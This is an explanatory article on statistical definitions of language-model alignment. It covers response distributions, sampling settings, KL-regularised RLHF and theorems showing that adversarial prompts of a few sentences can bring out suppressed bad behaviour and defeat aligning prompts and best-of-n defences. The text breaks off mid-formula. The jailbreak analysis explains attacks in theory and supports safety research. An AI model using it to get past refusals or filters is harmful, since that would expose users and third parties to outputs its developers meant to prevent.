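# Statistical definitions of alignment: safe behaviour as a property of a language model's output distribution

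## A language model as a distribution over responses

A statistical definition of alignment is a criterion for whether an AI system behaves as intended, based on the probabilities of its outputs rather than on any single output. Such definitions suit language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because a language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. The user sees one response drawn from this distribution and may see a different one after sending the same prompt again. The model's safety therefore depends partly on responses that nobody has seen yet. Researchers have proposed several criteria: a high average score, a small probability of harm, a limit on the worst outcomes, closeness to a trusted model, or agreement with a desired distribution of responses.

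### From prompt to response

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its vocabulary typically holds between ten thousand and a few hundred thousand of them. The network takes the prompt as input and computes one number, a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then divides the exponential of each logit by the sum of all the exponentials, which gives probabilities that add up to 1. Since an exponential is never zero, every token gets some probability. The program draws one token at random according to these probabilities and appends it to the text, and the network computes new probabilities for the next position. This repeats until the program draws a special token that marks the end.

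The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. If a response has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, its probability is 0.18. The response distribution is the set of probabilities of all possible responses to a given prompt, under fixed sampling settings. It is too large to list. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, puts the number of possible hundred-token texts at roughly 10^470. The distribution is therefore specified only through the rule that gives the probability of each next token.

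The same multiplication makes any exact wording improbable. A text of a hundred tokens, each with probability 0.9, appears about once in 38,000 draws. Questions about safety therefore concern sets of responses. *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) notes that many strings express the same answer, so the probability of the answer is the sum over all of them. Similarly, the total probability of instructions for making a poison may be significant even if the probability of each phrasing is negligible.

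### Sampling settings

Developers rarely sample from the softmax probabilities unchanged. For example, if there were only four possible next tokens, the usual settings would change their probabilities as follows.

| Setting | Token A | Token B | Token C | Token D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling (temperature 1) | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.910 | 0.074 | 0.015 | 0.0002 |
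| Temperature 2 | 0.497 | 0.266 | 0.178 | 0.059 |
| Top-k with k = 2 | 0.778 | 0.222 | 0 | 0 |
| Top-p with p = 0.95 | 0.707 | 0.202 | 0.091 | 0 |
| Greedy decoding | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Temperature sampling divides every logit by a constant, the temperature, before the softmax. Low temperatures favour the most probable token and high temperatures flatten the distribution, but no temperature above zero removes a token. Truncation methods remove tokens and rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to one. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest group whose combined probability reaches p. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so it is the same as top-k sampling with k = 1, as *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* (2022) points out.

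The argument for truncation is that small errors accumulate. Aboulalaâ calculates that if implausible tokens have a combined probability of 3% at each step, a 500-token response is almost certain to contain at least one. Every later token is then conditioned on that mistake.

Greedy decoding yields one fixed response per prompt, which need not be the most probable one. For example, a model might begin with a particular refusal phrase with probability 0.6, then continue in one of ten equally probable ways. With probability 0.4, it gives one particular harmful answer instead. Greedy decoding produces one of the ten refusals, which has probability 0.06, even though the harmful answer is the most probable single response at 0.4.

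In practice, even greedy decoding is not perfectly repeatable. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) ran 876 harmful prompts through four open models at temperature 0, with five random seeds each. The safety label changed between seeds for 5% to 12% of the prompts, depending on the model. Larsen attributes these changes partly to rounding in the graphics processors and partly to noise in the labelling.

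So a claim about "the model" is a claim about the model with its settings, which outsiders often do not know. Aboulalaâ reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google use a default temperature of 1.0 in their programming interfaces but do not disclose the settings for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, while DeepSeek documents a temperature of 0.6 with p = 0.95. Users are also losing control over the settings. OpenRouter (2026), a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, tells its users that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores temperature, top-p and top-k.

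### Judges

A probability of harm also requires a judge to decide which responses are harmful. The judge may be a person, a rule or another model. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) used a model that gave each response one of five scores between 0 and 1, and counted scores of at least 0.75 as harmful. A different threshold would have given different probabilities for the same responses.

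Judges also disagree with each other. Larsen had two models label responses as refusal, partial compliance or compliance under the same instructions. They agreed 89.1% of the time, but Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was only 0.62. These figures imply that the two models would have agreed about 71% of the time by chance, as one might expect when most responses are plain refusals. For Llama 3.1 8B, switching judges changed the share of prompts with unstable labels from 32% to 27.3%. Angell and colleagues add that a sufficiently capable misaligned system could produce harmful responses that the judge does not recognise, a possibility that no agreement statistic can rule out.

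### Two sources of chance

Using a language model involves two random draws. The first is the prompt, drawn from a prompt distribution that describes how often users send each possible prompt. The second is the response, which the sampler draws given that prompt. Angell and colleagues treat these as two separate axes of safety evaluation and observe that existing work mostly varies the prompt, with only one or a few responses sampled for each.

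The table shows why this matters, using an invented model with three prompts and four possible responses to each. Each response cell gives the response's probability and the judge's label. The last column gives the harm probability, which is the chance that one sampled response to that prompt is harmful.

| Prompt | Share of prompts | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Response 4 | Harm probability |
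|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How to reset a router | 90% | 0.60, acceptable | 0.25, acceptable | 0.10, acceptable | 0.05, acceptable | 0 |
| Which cleaning products are dangerous to mix | 9% | 0.70, acceptable | 0.20, acceptable | 0.08, acceptable | 0.02, harmful | 0.02 |
| A request for an email that tricks people out of their bank passwords | 1% | 0.55, acceptable | 0.25, acceptable | 0.15, harmful | 0.05, harmful | 0.20 |

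A tester who samples one response per prompt sees three acceptable responses with probability 1 × 0.98 × 0.80, or about 78%. If the tester instead reads only the most probable response to each prompt, all three are acceptable every time. A second model might be a thousand times safer on the email request, with a harm probability of 0.0002. A single acceptable response to that request has probability 0.80 under the first model and 0.9998 under the second, so seeing one favours the safer model by a factor of only 1.25. A harmful response would be more informative because it proves that the harm probability is above zero, but it doesn't show how large that probability is.

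### The two choices in every definition

Is the model in the table aligned? The numbers are all there, and the question still has no answer until someone makes two choices.

One choice in a definition is how to treat prompts. If each prompt is weighted by how often users send it, the average harm probability is 0.09 × 0.02 + 0.01 × 0.20, or 0.38%. A test set with the three prompts in equal numbers would give 7.3%. A definition may instead require good behaviour on every prompt in a list, so that the relevant figure is the highest harm probability, which is 20% for the email request. If harm probability must stay below 1%, the model passes on average but fails on two of the three prompts individually. A definition may also allow an adversary to write any text, including a jailbreak, which is a prompt that raises the harm probability of a model trained to refuse. The figures in the table don't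 give an upper limit on harm probability in that case.

The other choice is how to summarise the responses to a prompt. Suppose the judge also scores the four responses to the email request, on a scale from −1 to +1, as +0.8, +0.5, −0.4 and −1. The mean score is about +0.46, which seems acceptable, but the total probability of harmful responses is 0.20. The average score over the worst tenth of outcomes, a measure of the tail, is −0.7. A definition can also be based on whether the support, the set of responses with more than zero probability, contains anything harmful, as it does here. Finally, a definition can measure the distance between this distribution and one that people already trust or want, without using scores.

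Any combination of these choices is possible, so two people who both say a model "is safe 99% of the time" may mean quite different things.

### At least one failure in many draws

Small harm probabilities matter because people use the models so much. If each draw is harmful with probability p, independently of the others, then all n draws are harmless with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one harmful response is therefore

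1 − (1 − p)^n.

When p is one in a million and n is a million draws, the chance of at least one harmful response is about 63%. Angell and colleagues use the same figures for a day of deployment but equate this chance with n × p, which equals 1. That product is the expected number of harmful responses, and it approximates the chance of at least one only when it is far below 1. About 37% of such days have no harmful responses, another 37% have exactly one, and the remaining 26% have two or more. With ten million draws a day, the chance of a day without any harmful responses is about one in 22,000.

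The value of p in the formula depends on how the prompts are chosen. If they arrive at random, p is the average probability of a harmful response over the prompt distribution, and ten messages to the invented model have a 3.7% chance of producing at least one harmful response. If a user sends the email request ten times, p is 0.20 and the chance is 89%. Angell and colleagues found the same effect in real models when they sampled repeatedly from ones that looked safe under greedy decoding.

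### Measuring the distance between two distributions

Definitions that compare a model with a trusted one need a measure of distance between the two. For example, a prompt might have only two possible responses, refuse and comply. The reference model, which is the starting point, refuses with probability 0.90 and complies with probability 0.10. After further training, these probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01.

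The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of responses. Here it is 0.09, so the two models' probabilities of giving a harmful response differ by at most 0.09, whichever responses the judge counts as harmful.

KL divergence is the average log-ratio between the two probabilities of a response, over draws from the first distribution:

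KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) log (P(y) / Q(y)).

From the trained model to the reference it is 0.99 × log(0.99/0.90) + 0.01 × log(0.01/0.10), or 0.071 with natural logarithms. In the other direction it is 0.144, so the order matters. It matters most at zero. If the reference never complied and the trained model did so once in a hundred draws, the divergence from trained model to reference would be infinite, while the total variation distance would be a mere 0.01. (Max-divergence, a stricter relative, takes the largest log-ratio instead of the average.)

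Researchers often work with KL divergence even when they care about total variation. *On a divergence-based prior analysis of stick-breaking processes* (2023), a statistics paper, gives the usual reasons: total variation is often hard to compute, and Pinsker's inequality bounds it by the square root of half the KL divergence. For language models, KL divergence is also convenient because the divergence between two response distributions splits into a sum of terms, one per token.

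### What training with human feedback aims at

KL divergence also appears in the training itself. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare responses, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and training pushes the language model towards responses with a high predicted reward. Reward alone would be a poor target. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the model with the highest expected reward puts all its probability on the top-scoring response, or on several if they tie. This would hold even for a reward that captured human preferences perfectly. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference model:

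J(π) = E_π[r(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here π is the model in training, r(y) is the reward for response y, and β sets the weight of the penalty. The distribution that maximises J is

π_opt(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z rescales the total to 1. In words, it is the reference distribution with each response reweighted by the exponential of its reward. To see why, substitute this expression back into the objective, which becomes β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π_opt). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is largest, at zero, only when π equals π_opt. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, prove that a fixed cap on the divergence, in place of a penalty, leads to the same family of solutions.

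Suppose the earlier reference model, which complies with probability 0.10, is optimized with a reward of 1 for refusal and 0 for compliance. The optimum complies 3.9% of the time with β = 1, 1.5% with β = 0.5, and about five times in a million with β = 0.1. Zhao (2026) notes in *From Approximation to Emergence* that as β shrinks further, the optimum concentrates on the best-rewarded responses that the reference supports. The other supported responses still keep a nonzero probability. Even at five in a million, a million draws produce at least one compliant response with probability 99%.

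Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, explain why an optimal model gives some probability to every response that the reference allows. If a model gives no probability to one of these responses, moving a tiny amount ε onto it changes the reward in proportion to ε but lowers the penalty in proportion to ε log(1/ε). The second change is larger when ε is small enough, so such a move improves the objective. Responses outside the support of the reference still get no probability, because any probability on them would make the penalty infinite.

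These statements describe the exact optimum, which training only approaches. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) finds the same objective behind RLHF and training on rewards that a program can verify, such as those for correct answers in mathematics, but notes that practical algorithms optimise approximations to it. Matrenok and colleagues mention that some recent methods drop the penalty. Even then, the softmax gives every token some probability, so a harmful response can become extremely rare but not impossible.

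Giving a harmful response a probability of exactly zero takes a different kind of rule. Truncated sampling can do it by accident, when it deletes a token in that response. Korbak and colleagues describe a deliberate version, in which the target is the reference distribution with every unacceptable response deleted and the remaining probabilities rescaled. A developer can sample from it by discarding each response that a filter rejects and drawing again. Only responses that the filter rejects then have zero probability. A harmful response that it misses becomes slightly more probable than before, because the rescaling spreads the deleted probability over everything that remains.

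## Alignment as a high expected score

RLHF trains a model to give responses with a high average reward, so a natural first definition of alignment is a high average score. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) built a theory on this definition, called Behavior Expectation Bounds, in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*. Their main theorem shows that, under its assumptions, a model can have a nearly perfect average score and still behave badly after a prompt of a few sentences. The proof needs little more than Bayes' rule, so the result's importance depends on whether real models meet the assumptions.

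### The expected behaviour score

The theory starts from a function B that gives every sentence a score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) on one kind of behaviour, such as honesty or politeness. The expected behaviour score of a model P is the average of B over sentences drawn from the model:

B_P = E_{s∼P}[B(s)].

If the model first receives a prompt s*, its expected score, written B_P(s*), is the average over the sentences it might produce next. Each behaviour has its own score, so a model may do well on politeness and badly on honesty. Wolf and colleagues call a model γ-prompt-misalignable, where γ is a negative number, if for every ε > 0 some prompt brings its expected score below γ + ε.

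An average score is easy to estimate from samples and is close to what RLHF maximises. However, many good responses can outweigh a rare disastrous one. The theorem concerns a different weakness, which is that the average score without a hostile prompt is a poor guide to the average with one.

### A mixture of good and bad

A language model learns from many sources, some civil and some vicious. Wolf and colleagues therefore treat its distribution over texts as a mixture with one component per source. They put the ill-behaved components into one group and the rest into another, which gives

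P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊.

Drawing a text from this mixture is equivalent to picking P₋ with probability α, or P₊ otherwise, and sampling the whole text from that component. Without a prompt, the expected score is therefore the average of the two components' expected scores, weighted by α and 1 − α. Suppose α is e^−20, or about two in a billion, P₋ always scores −1, and P₊ always scores +1. The model's expected score is then 0.999999996, yet a tester sampling without a prompt would need about 485 million draws, on average, to see one text from the ill-behaved component.

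The theorem requires the mixture to be "α, β, γ-distinguishable". This means, first of all, that α is above zero. The ill-behaved component must also have an expected score of γ or less after every possible prompt:

B_{P₋}(s*) ≤ γ < 0 for all s*.

Finally, the two components must remain different however long the text becomes. If P₋ has written some sentences s, the KL divergence between the components' distributions for the next sentence must exceed β on average:

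E_{s∼P₋}[KL(P₋(·|s) ‖ P₊(·|s))] > β.

In plain words, β is the least evidence that another sentence from P₋ gives, on average, that P₋ and not P₊ is the writer. With natural logarithms, a β of 5 means that a typical sentence multiplies the odds by about e^5, or 148. (This β has nothing to do with the penalty weight β in the RLHF objective.)

### Why a few sentences are enough

Suppose an attacker enters a prompt s of k sentences. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the model continues as P₋ are now

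[α / (1 − α)] × [P₋(s) / P₊(s)].

The logarithm of the second ratio is a sum of k terms, one per sentence. If the sentences are sampled from P₋, each term averages more than β, so the sum averages more than kβ. At least one text has a sum at least as large as this average. An attacker who uses that text as the prompt multiplies the odds of P₋ by more than e^{kβ}.

The model's responses to this prompt still come from a mixture of the two components, but the weight of P₊ is now at most e^{−kβ}/α. Scores run from −1 to +1, so a component with this weight can move the expected score by at most 2e^{−kβ}/α. The model is therefore within ε of the ill-behaved component's score once the prompt has

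k = (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4) / β

sentences. (The argument works with log 2 in place of log 4; the published proof leaves a factor of two to spare.)

With log 1/α = 20, β = 5 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 4.7, so five sentences are enough. The table follows this example and assumes that each sentence multiplies the odds by exactly e^5.

| Sentences in the prompt | Weight of P₋ | Expected score |
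|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000000002 | 0.999999996 |
| 1 | 0.0000003 | 0.9999994 |
| 2 | 0.000045 | 0.9999 |
| 3 | 0.0067 | 0.987 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.993 | −0.987 |

The collapse is sudden. A tester who stopped this attack after three sentences would report an expected score of 0.987, but two more sentences would make the model almost entirely bad.

Wolf and colleagues conclude that an adversary can still elicit a behaviour if training makes it less likely without removing it, because α appears in the formula only as a logarithm. Making α a million times smaller adds 13.8 to the numerator, so the attacker needs fewer than three extra sentences when β is 5.

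The optimum of the RLHF objective reweights responses exponentially by reward. If responses from P₊ earn +1 and responses from P₋ earn −1, a penalty weight of 0.1 divides the odds of P₋ by e^20, or almost half a billion. Four more sentences undo this reduction, and halving the penalty weight raises the number needed to eight.

Prompts that work can be common. In an appendix, Wolf and colleagues bound the length at which a random text from P₋ succeeds with probability 1 − δ, assuming that each sentence adds at most σ² to the variance of the log-ratio. The required length is twice the length given by the earlier formula or 4σ²/(β²δ), whichever is larger. In the example, if σ/β is 0.35, at least 90% of ten-sentence texts from P₋ would succeed.

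### What common defences add

Three more theorems cover defences that leave the model unchanged. A developer may put an aligning prompt before the user's text. In a conversation, the model's polite replies become part of the prompt and count as evidence for P₊. The developer may also sample n responses and release only the best one. None of these defences prevents misalignment under the theorems' assumptions, but each lengthens the prompt an attacker needs. The examples below keep β at 5 and set δ, the accepted chance that the bound fails, to 0.1.

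| Defence | Sentences added to the bound | Example | Added length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligning prompt of L sentences | (β′/β)L + (σ/β)√(L/δ) + 1 | L = 10 | 19.5 |
| Conversation with n replies of L sentences | n[(β′/β)L + (σ/β)√(nL/δ) + 1] | n = 4, L = 1 | 18.9 |
| Best of n responses | (log n)/β | n = 1,000 | 1.4 |

Here β′ is an upper limit on the average evidence that a well-behaved sentence gives for P₊, and the examples assume that β′/β is 1.5. The length of the reply that the attacker needs therefore grows in proportion to the length of the aligning prompt. The extra sentence in the formula is a bad one that the attacker uses as a trigger, because the theorem assumes that the components differ by at least β only after text that ends with a bad sentence. The results for aligning prompts and conversations also assume that P₋ is more likely than P₊ to produce any given bad sentence.

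Best-of-n selection has the same logarithmic weakness as training, because multiplying the number of samples by a thousand adds only 1.4 sentences to the prompt needed to defeat it. After the five-sentence prompt, each response comes from P₋ with probability 0.993, and the chance that all of 1,000 responses do so is only 0.1%. In every other case, a reward that recognises bad responses would pick a good one. A sixth sentence raises the chance that all 1,000 come from P₋ to 96%.

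### The Llama 2 experiments

Nobody can extract P₋ and P₊ from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues used two models as stand-ins. Llama 2 13B chat, a Meta model trained with RLHF, served as P₊ because it already behaved well. A copy fine-tuned on statements that express one undesirable trait served as P₋. The statements came from Perez and colleagues (2022), whose collection has 500 on each side of more than 100 behaviours. The main tests used disagreeableness and hostility to immigration as the traits.

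For agreeableness, the KL divergence between the stand-ins stayed between about 20 and 30 per sentence, which gave estimates of 20 for β and 30 for β′. The variance suggested a σ² of about 50, which makes σ/β about 0.35. For hostility to immigration, β was roughly half as large. These figures are rough because each estimate of the divergence came from 64 continuations of only eight tokens, averaged over ten prompts. The experiment also measured β′ and σ on text generated by P₋, although the theorem defines them on text generated by P₊, and KL divergence depends on which of the two distributions the text comes from.

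Another experiment tested the attack. The researchers sampled prompts from a fine-tuned model and fed them to the chat model one sentence at a time. If the theory is right, the divergence from P₋ to the chat model should start near log 1/α, fall by about β per sentence and level off at zero. A line through the divergences for the first three sentences crossed zero at (log 1/α)/β, or about three sentences.

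To check this prediction, Wolf and colleagues sampled 32 responses after each sentence of ten prompts and labelled them by hand. All the responses were good after one sentence but turned bad within a few, which the researchers describe as similar to the predicted length. Llama's default aligning prompt delayed the change by about one sentence. The theorem allows a much longer delay, since even a one-sentence aligning prompt adds 3.6 sentences to the bound under the estimates above. The bounds are upper limits, so shorter attacks do not contradict them.

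The prompt format complicates this success. The chat model became misaligned in an experiment where each sentence ended with the marker that closes a user's turn in Llama's chat format. It stayed well-behaved in the experiment that estimated β, where line breaks separated the sentences. Wolf and colleagues chose line breaks there because they needed a P₊ that would stay well-behaved.

In a mixture that gives P₋ weight α, P(s) is at least αP₋(s), so no text can be more than 1/α times as probable under P₋ as under the whole model. The divergence between P₋ and the model must therefore fall towards zero as the prompt grows, as it did with the markers. With line breaks it stayed at 20 or more per sentence. Over ten sentences that adds up to 200, so the stand-in would need a weight below e^−200 to be a component of the chat model. Bad sentences alone were apparently not enough, and the markers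 may have contributed some of the attack's effect.

### Whether RLHF makes bad behaviour easier to reach

Wolf and colleagues repeated the attack on the pretrained Llama 2 13B, which had no alignment training. Its behaviour worsened more gradually, with some bad responses after a single sentence. Its estimated β was between 1 and 2, about a fifth of the chat model's value in the same kind of test. They conjecture that RLHF lowers α but raises β, making bad behaviour rarer but easier to bring out with the right prompt.

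The two changes could cancel out. If training reduced α from e^−5 to e^−25 while β rose from 1 to 5, the ratio (log 1/α)/β would be 5 before and after. The model would look hundreds of millions of times safer without a prompt, but an attack of about the same length would still succeed.

The evidence for this is weak. The pretrained model's prompts used line breaks, while the chat model's used turn markers, which a pretrained model has not learned to interpret. The fivefold difference may therefore partly reflect the prompt format. Wolf and colleagues call the finding preliminary and leave the conjecture open.

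Later work points to a simpler effect of alignment training. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) fits a Bayesian formula to the way models pick up a behaviour from examples in the prompt. One parameter is the prior probability of the behaviour, which corresponds to α. Others describe how quickly examples shift the odds, and together they play the role of β. In a comparison of the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, alignment training had lowered the prior of harmful behaviour but had not changed how readily the model learned it from examples. This supports the claim that training weakens bad behaviour without removing it, but not the idea that training also raises β.

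Arora and colleagues also trained small models from scratch on text from five artificial sources, then fine-tuned them on only one. Light fine-tuning mainly changed the prior. Heavier fine-tuning also damaged what the models had learned about the other four sources, although larger models needed more fine-tuning before this happened. So training can do more than reweight, at least in small models, but it then damages learned information that might be useful elsewhere.

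*f-GRPO and Beyond*, a 2026 paper on alignment algorithms, compared the internal representations of safe and harmful prompts in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model before and after alignment. Every method tested moved the two groups further apart. The paper treats this separation as a sign of robustness, citing earlier evidence that the two go together, but it could also be read as favouring the conjecture. Both readings could be right. A model has to tell harmful requests from harmless ones to refuse them, and this ability is different from the divergence between two components of its output.

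### Does such a mixture exist?

The abstract of the original paper applies the result, within the limits of the framework, to "any behavior that has a finite probability of being exhibited by the model". The framework covers fewer cases than that phrase suggests. For example, if a model ignores its prompt and writes a bad sentence 1% of the time, bad behaviour has a positive probability, but no prompt can raise it.

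The theorem does not apply here because the model has no component that stays bad. The probability of ten bad sentences in a row is 10^−20, and the probability of a hundred is 10^−200. The weight of a component that wrote only bad sentences could not exceed the probability of a bad run of any length, and that probability shrinks toward zero as the run gets longer, so the weight would be zero. The theorem also does not apply to a model that sometimes slips into a bad character but has a fixed chance of recovering at each sentence. So although the softmax gives every token a nonzero probability, α in the theorem's sense can still be zero.

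Wolf and colleagues reply that a mixture is a natural description of a model trained on many sources. As evidence, they report that for 100 behaviours, a simple classifier could tell desirable from undesirable prompts using the internal representations of Llama models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, with an average accuracy of about 95%. From this result they derive an approximate split of the next-token probabilities into a bad part and a remainder.

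The classifier result is weaker support than it may appear. It shows that the model represents good and bad text differently, which would also be true of a model that recognised bad text and always refused to continue it. The theorem requires that bad text in the prompt makes bad text in the response more likely, sentence after sentence, by the amount Bayes' rule prescribes.

The idea that one model contains many characters has since gained support. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues that language models learn to simulate diverse characters during pretraining, and that later training elicits and refines one of them, the Assistant. Its evidence from behaviour, generalisation and the models' internals is consistent with a mixture of characters, but doesn't establish that the mixture has fixed weights or includes a bad character that never recovers.

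The requirement that P₋ behave badly after every prompt is demanding. If B measures harmfulness, P₋ must give harmful answers even to a question about resetting a router. This is easier to imagine for a personality trait such as disagreeableness, which can affect any reply, than for instructions on making a poison. The experiments tested personality traits. However, the proof uses the requirement only for the prompt it constructs, which is text that P₋ itself might write. It would therefore be enough to assume that P₋ stays bad after its own text, which is more plausible.

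Other results reach a similar conclusion without using the mixture. Su, Kempe and Ullrich prove a separate jailbreak theorem. In *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, Jiang and Haghtalab (2025) prove that for almost all settings of the weights, a standard transformer can produce any output from some input. Their attacker controls the numerical vectors that enter the network, whereas a user can only choose tokens, each of which has a fixed vector. They note that the theorem therefore doesn't directly cover attacks by prompt. It also gives no method for finding the input that produces a given output.

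### Whether the evidence keeps adding up

The theorem assumes that the hundredth bad sentence provides as much evidence as the first. Real models seem to learn less from each additional example. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.1 8B up to 128 examples of answers that fit a persona, such as a psychopathic or narcissistic one. They took the personas from the same collection that Wolf and colleagues had used. The log-odds of an answer in character followed the formula

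log-odds = b + cN^{1−η},

where N is the number of examples, b reflects the model's initial inclination and η is a positive number that makes the growth slower than linear. (The letters here differ from theirs, to avoid a clash with α.)

The formula's predictions for data left out of the fitting had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's probabilities. It also predicted how many examples would make the persona dominant, with a correlation of 0.97. As in the table above, behaviour changed slowly at first and then abruptly. However, Bigelow and colleagues studied only yes-or-no answers, and their formula fits averages over many prompts better than individual prompts.

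In an appendix, Wolf and colleagues had allowed for this possibility by letting the divergence per sentence fall as β/n^η, with η between 0 and 1. The total evidence after n sentences is then about βn^{1−η}. This still grows without limit, so a long enough prompt still works, but it may have to be much longer. With η = 0.5, the prompt in the earlier example needs about 23 sentences instead of five, and doubling log 1/α from 20 to 40 raises this to about 76. Reducing α therefore gives much better protection than under the original theorem.

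If the evidence faded so fast that its total had a ceiling, a small enough α would be safe against this attack at any length. Bigelow and colleagues found no such ceiling within 128 examples, although they chose harmful personas that the model could adopt within that range. The context window, which limits how much text a model can take in at once, also puts a ceiling on the evidence, but it would offer no protection at the prompt lengths in these experiments.

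### Sentences, frozen weights and filters

Wolf and colleagues score only the next sentence. A reply that starts rudely and then apologises therefore counts as bad, as would one that agrees to a dangerous request but then gives useless instructions. Their human labels also depended only on the first sentence of each response. They say that paragraphs could be the unit instead, with different values of α and β. The proof would still hold, but the estimates from single sentences might not. The experiments provide little guidance on dangerous instructions, where the harm lies in a long and accurate answer.

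The theorem also assumes that the model's weights and internal activations are free from interference during use. Activation steering breaks this assumption by adding a chosen vector to the activations as the model runs. Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024), in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, analysed it with the same expected score, restricted to values of −1 and +1. If the vector separates good answers from bad ones with a sufficient margin, they prove that

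B ≥ tanh(κr + arctanh B₀),

where B₀ is the expected score without steering, r is the strength of the steering and κ combines the margin with a constant of the model. For any prompt that leaves B₀ above −1, strong enough steering guarantees a score close to +1.

This doesn't contradict the earlier theorem, because here the steering strength is chosen after the prompt. The five-sentence prompt in the example gives a B₀ of −0.987, and a guaranteed score of +0.9 then requires κr to be about 4. Each further bad sentence lowers arctanh B₀ by 2.5, so a strength fixed in advance would give a guarantee only up to a certain prompt length. Steering also makes the model less helpful. When the strength is small, this loss grows with its square, while the gain in alignment is roughly linear, so the follow-up recommends moderate steering.

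A bigger gap in the theorem is that it does not cover filters. The result for best-of-n selection assumes that the developer always releases one of the n responses, even if all are bad, but a filter can reject them all and return a fixed refusal. Filters also have problems, and Glukhov et al. (2024) call for new definitions of what censoring a language model's outputs should achieve. They suggest a syntactic form of censorship that can provide guarantees.

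A filter could also inspect the prompt. In the mixture model, an attack that brings P₋ to even odds must be at least (1 − α)/α times as probable under P₋ as under P₊. A detector that computed this ratio would catch every such attack, and would flag text from P₊ with probability at most α/(1 − α), about two in a billion in the example. The difference between the components that makes the attack possible would therefore also make it easy to detect. But computing the ratio requires the true P₋ and P₊, or good approximations of them. An attacker needs only one successful prompt, so a rough approximation of P₋ can be enough, as the Llama experiments showed. A detector with an equally rough approximation could miss attacks written in a style that it models badly.

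## Alignment as little probability on harmful responses

A model can have a high average score and still give a few terrible responses. A more direct definition of alignment limits the total probability of harmful responses, however good the other responses are. Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024) developed this "statistical notion of alignment" in *Mission Impossible* and used it to argue that jailbreaks are unavoidable under current training methods. The definition is useful, but their main theorem gives almost no information about a well-trained model.

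### Harmful and safe zones

Su and colleagues split a prompt into a concept (what the prompt is about) and a query (the way of asking). In "Tell me how to make a bomb", the concept is bomb-making. An attacker might change the query by adding a string of odd symbols, or by setting the request in an imaginary world and asking the model to tell an avatar. In their slides, they state that the attacker controls the query but not the concept. Whether a response is harmful depends on the concept, since the same bomb instructions are dangerous however someone obtained them.

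Suppose a harmful concept has n possible responses, and a judge labels each one harmful or safe. The model's response distribution is a list of n probabilities that add up to 1. The set of all such lists is called a simplex, a shape with n − 1 dimensions. With three responses it is a triangle, and each corner is a distribution that always gives the same response. The model's distribution for a given prompt is a single point in the simplex.

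A threshold p divides the simplex into a harmful zone, which contains every distribution that gives harmful responses a total probability of at least p, and a safe zone, which contains the rest. If one of the three responses is harmful and p is 0.05, the safe zone is a thin strip along one edge of the triangle and covers 9.75% of the triangle's area. The invented model that wrote a harmful email 20% of the time would be in the harmful zone for that concept.

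The threshold limits how easily an attacker can get a harmful response by calling the model repeatedly. If each call produces one with probability p, the attacker needs 1/p calls on average. At p = 0.05 that is 20 calls, although 36% of attackers would still have no harmful response after 20. *InfAlign* (2024) considers this kind of attacker, who generates N responses and keeps the least safe one.

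A model in the safe zone can therefore still fail. The slides describe a jailbreak as the extraction of a single unintended response, and a model with a harm probability of 0.04 produces one every 25 calls on average. How strict the threshold must be depends on how many attempts the developer expects. To keep the chance of any success below 1% over a million attempts, the harm probability has to be at most about one in a hundred million.

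### The two theorems

Su and colleagues' first theorem concerns pretraining and assumes that the training text contains direct requests for harmful content along with answers to them. It bounds the average total variation distance between the model's responses and those of the process that produced the text. The bound is the error on the training prompts plus a term that shrinks with the square root of their number. If harmful requests are 1% of prompts, the average distance on them could be up to 100 times the overall average. With an overall average of 0.001, the average on harmful requests would be at most 0.1, so a pretrained model would imitate most of the harmful answers it had seen. This matches common experience with models that have had no safety training.

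The second theorem concerns models after alignment. Training involves random choices, such as the order of the data, so one procedure can produce many different models. For a given concept and prompt, each model is a point in the simplex, and the procedure gives a cloud of points. Su and colleagues treat alignment as an attempt to move this cloud from the harmful zone into the safe zone.

They also assume that an attacker can move a model's output distribution by a distance ε towards the harmful zone by rewriting the query. The theorem is that the attacker succeeds, with either the direct prompt or a rewritten one, with probability at least

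1 − γ_s(1 − Φ(a_ε)).

This probability is the chance that a model drawn from the cloud can be jailbroken on the chosen concept. It differs from the harm probability of any one model and from the share of prompts that work as jailbreaks.

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and a_ε is

a_ε = a + ε√(n − 1), with a ≈ (h − 1 − (n − 1)p) / √((n − 1)p(1 − p)),

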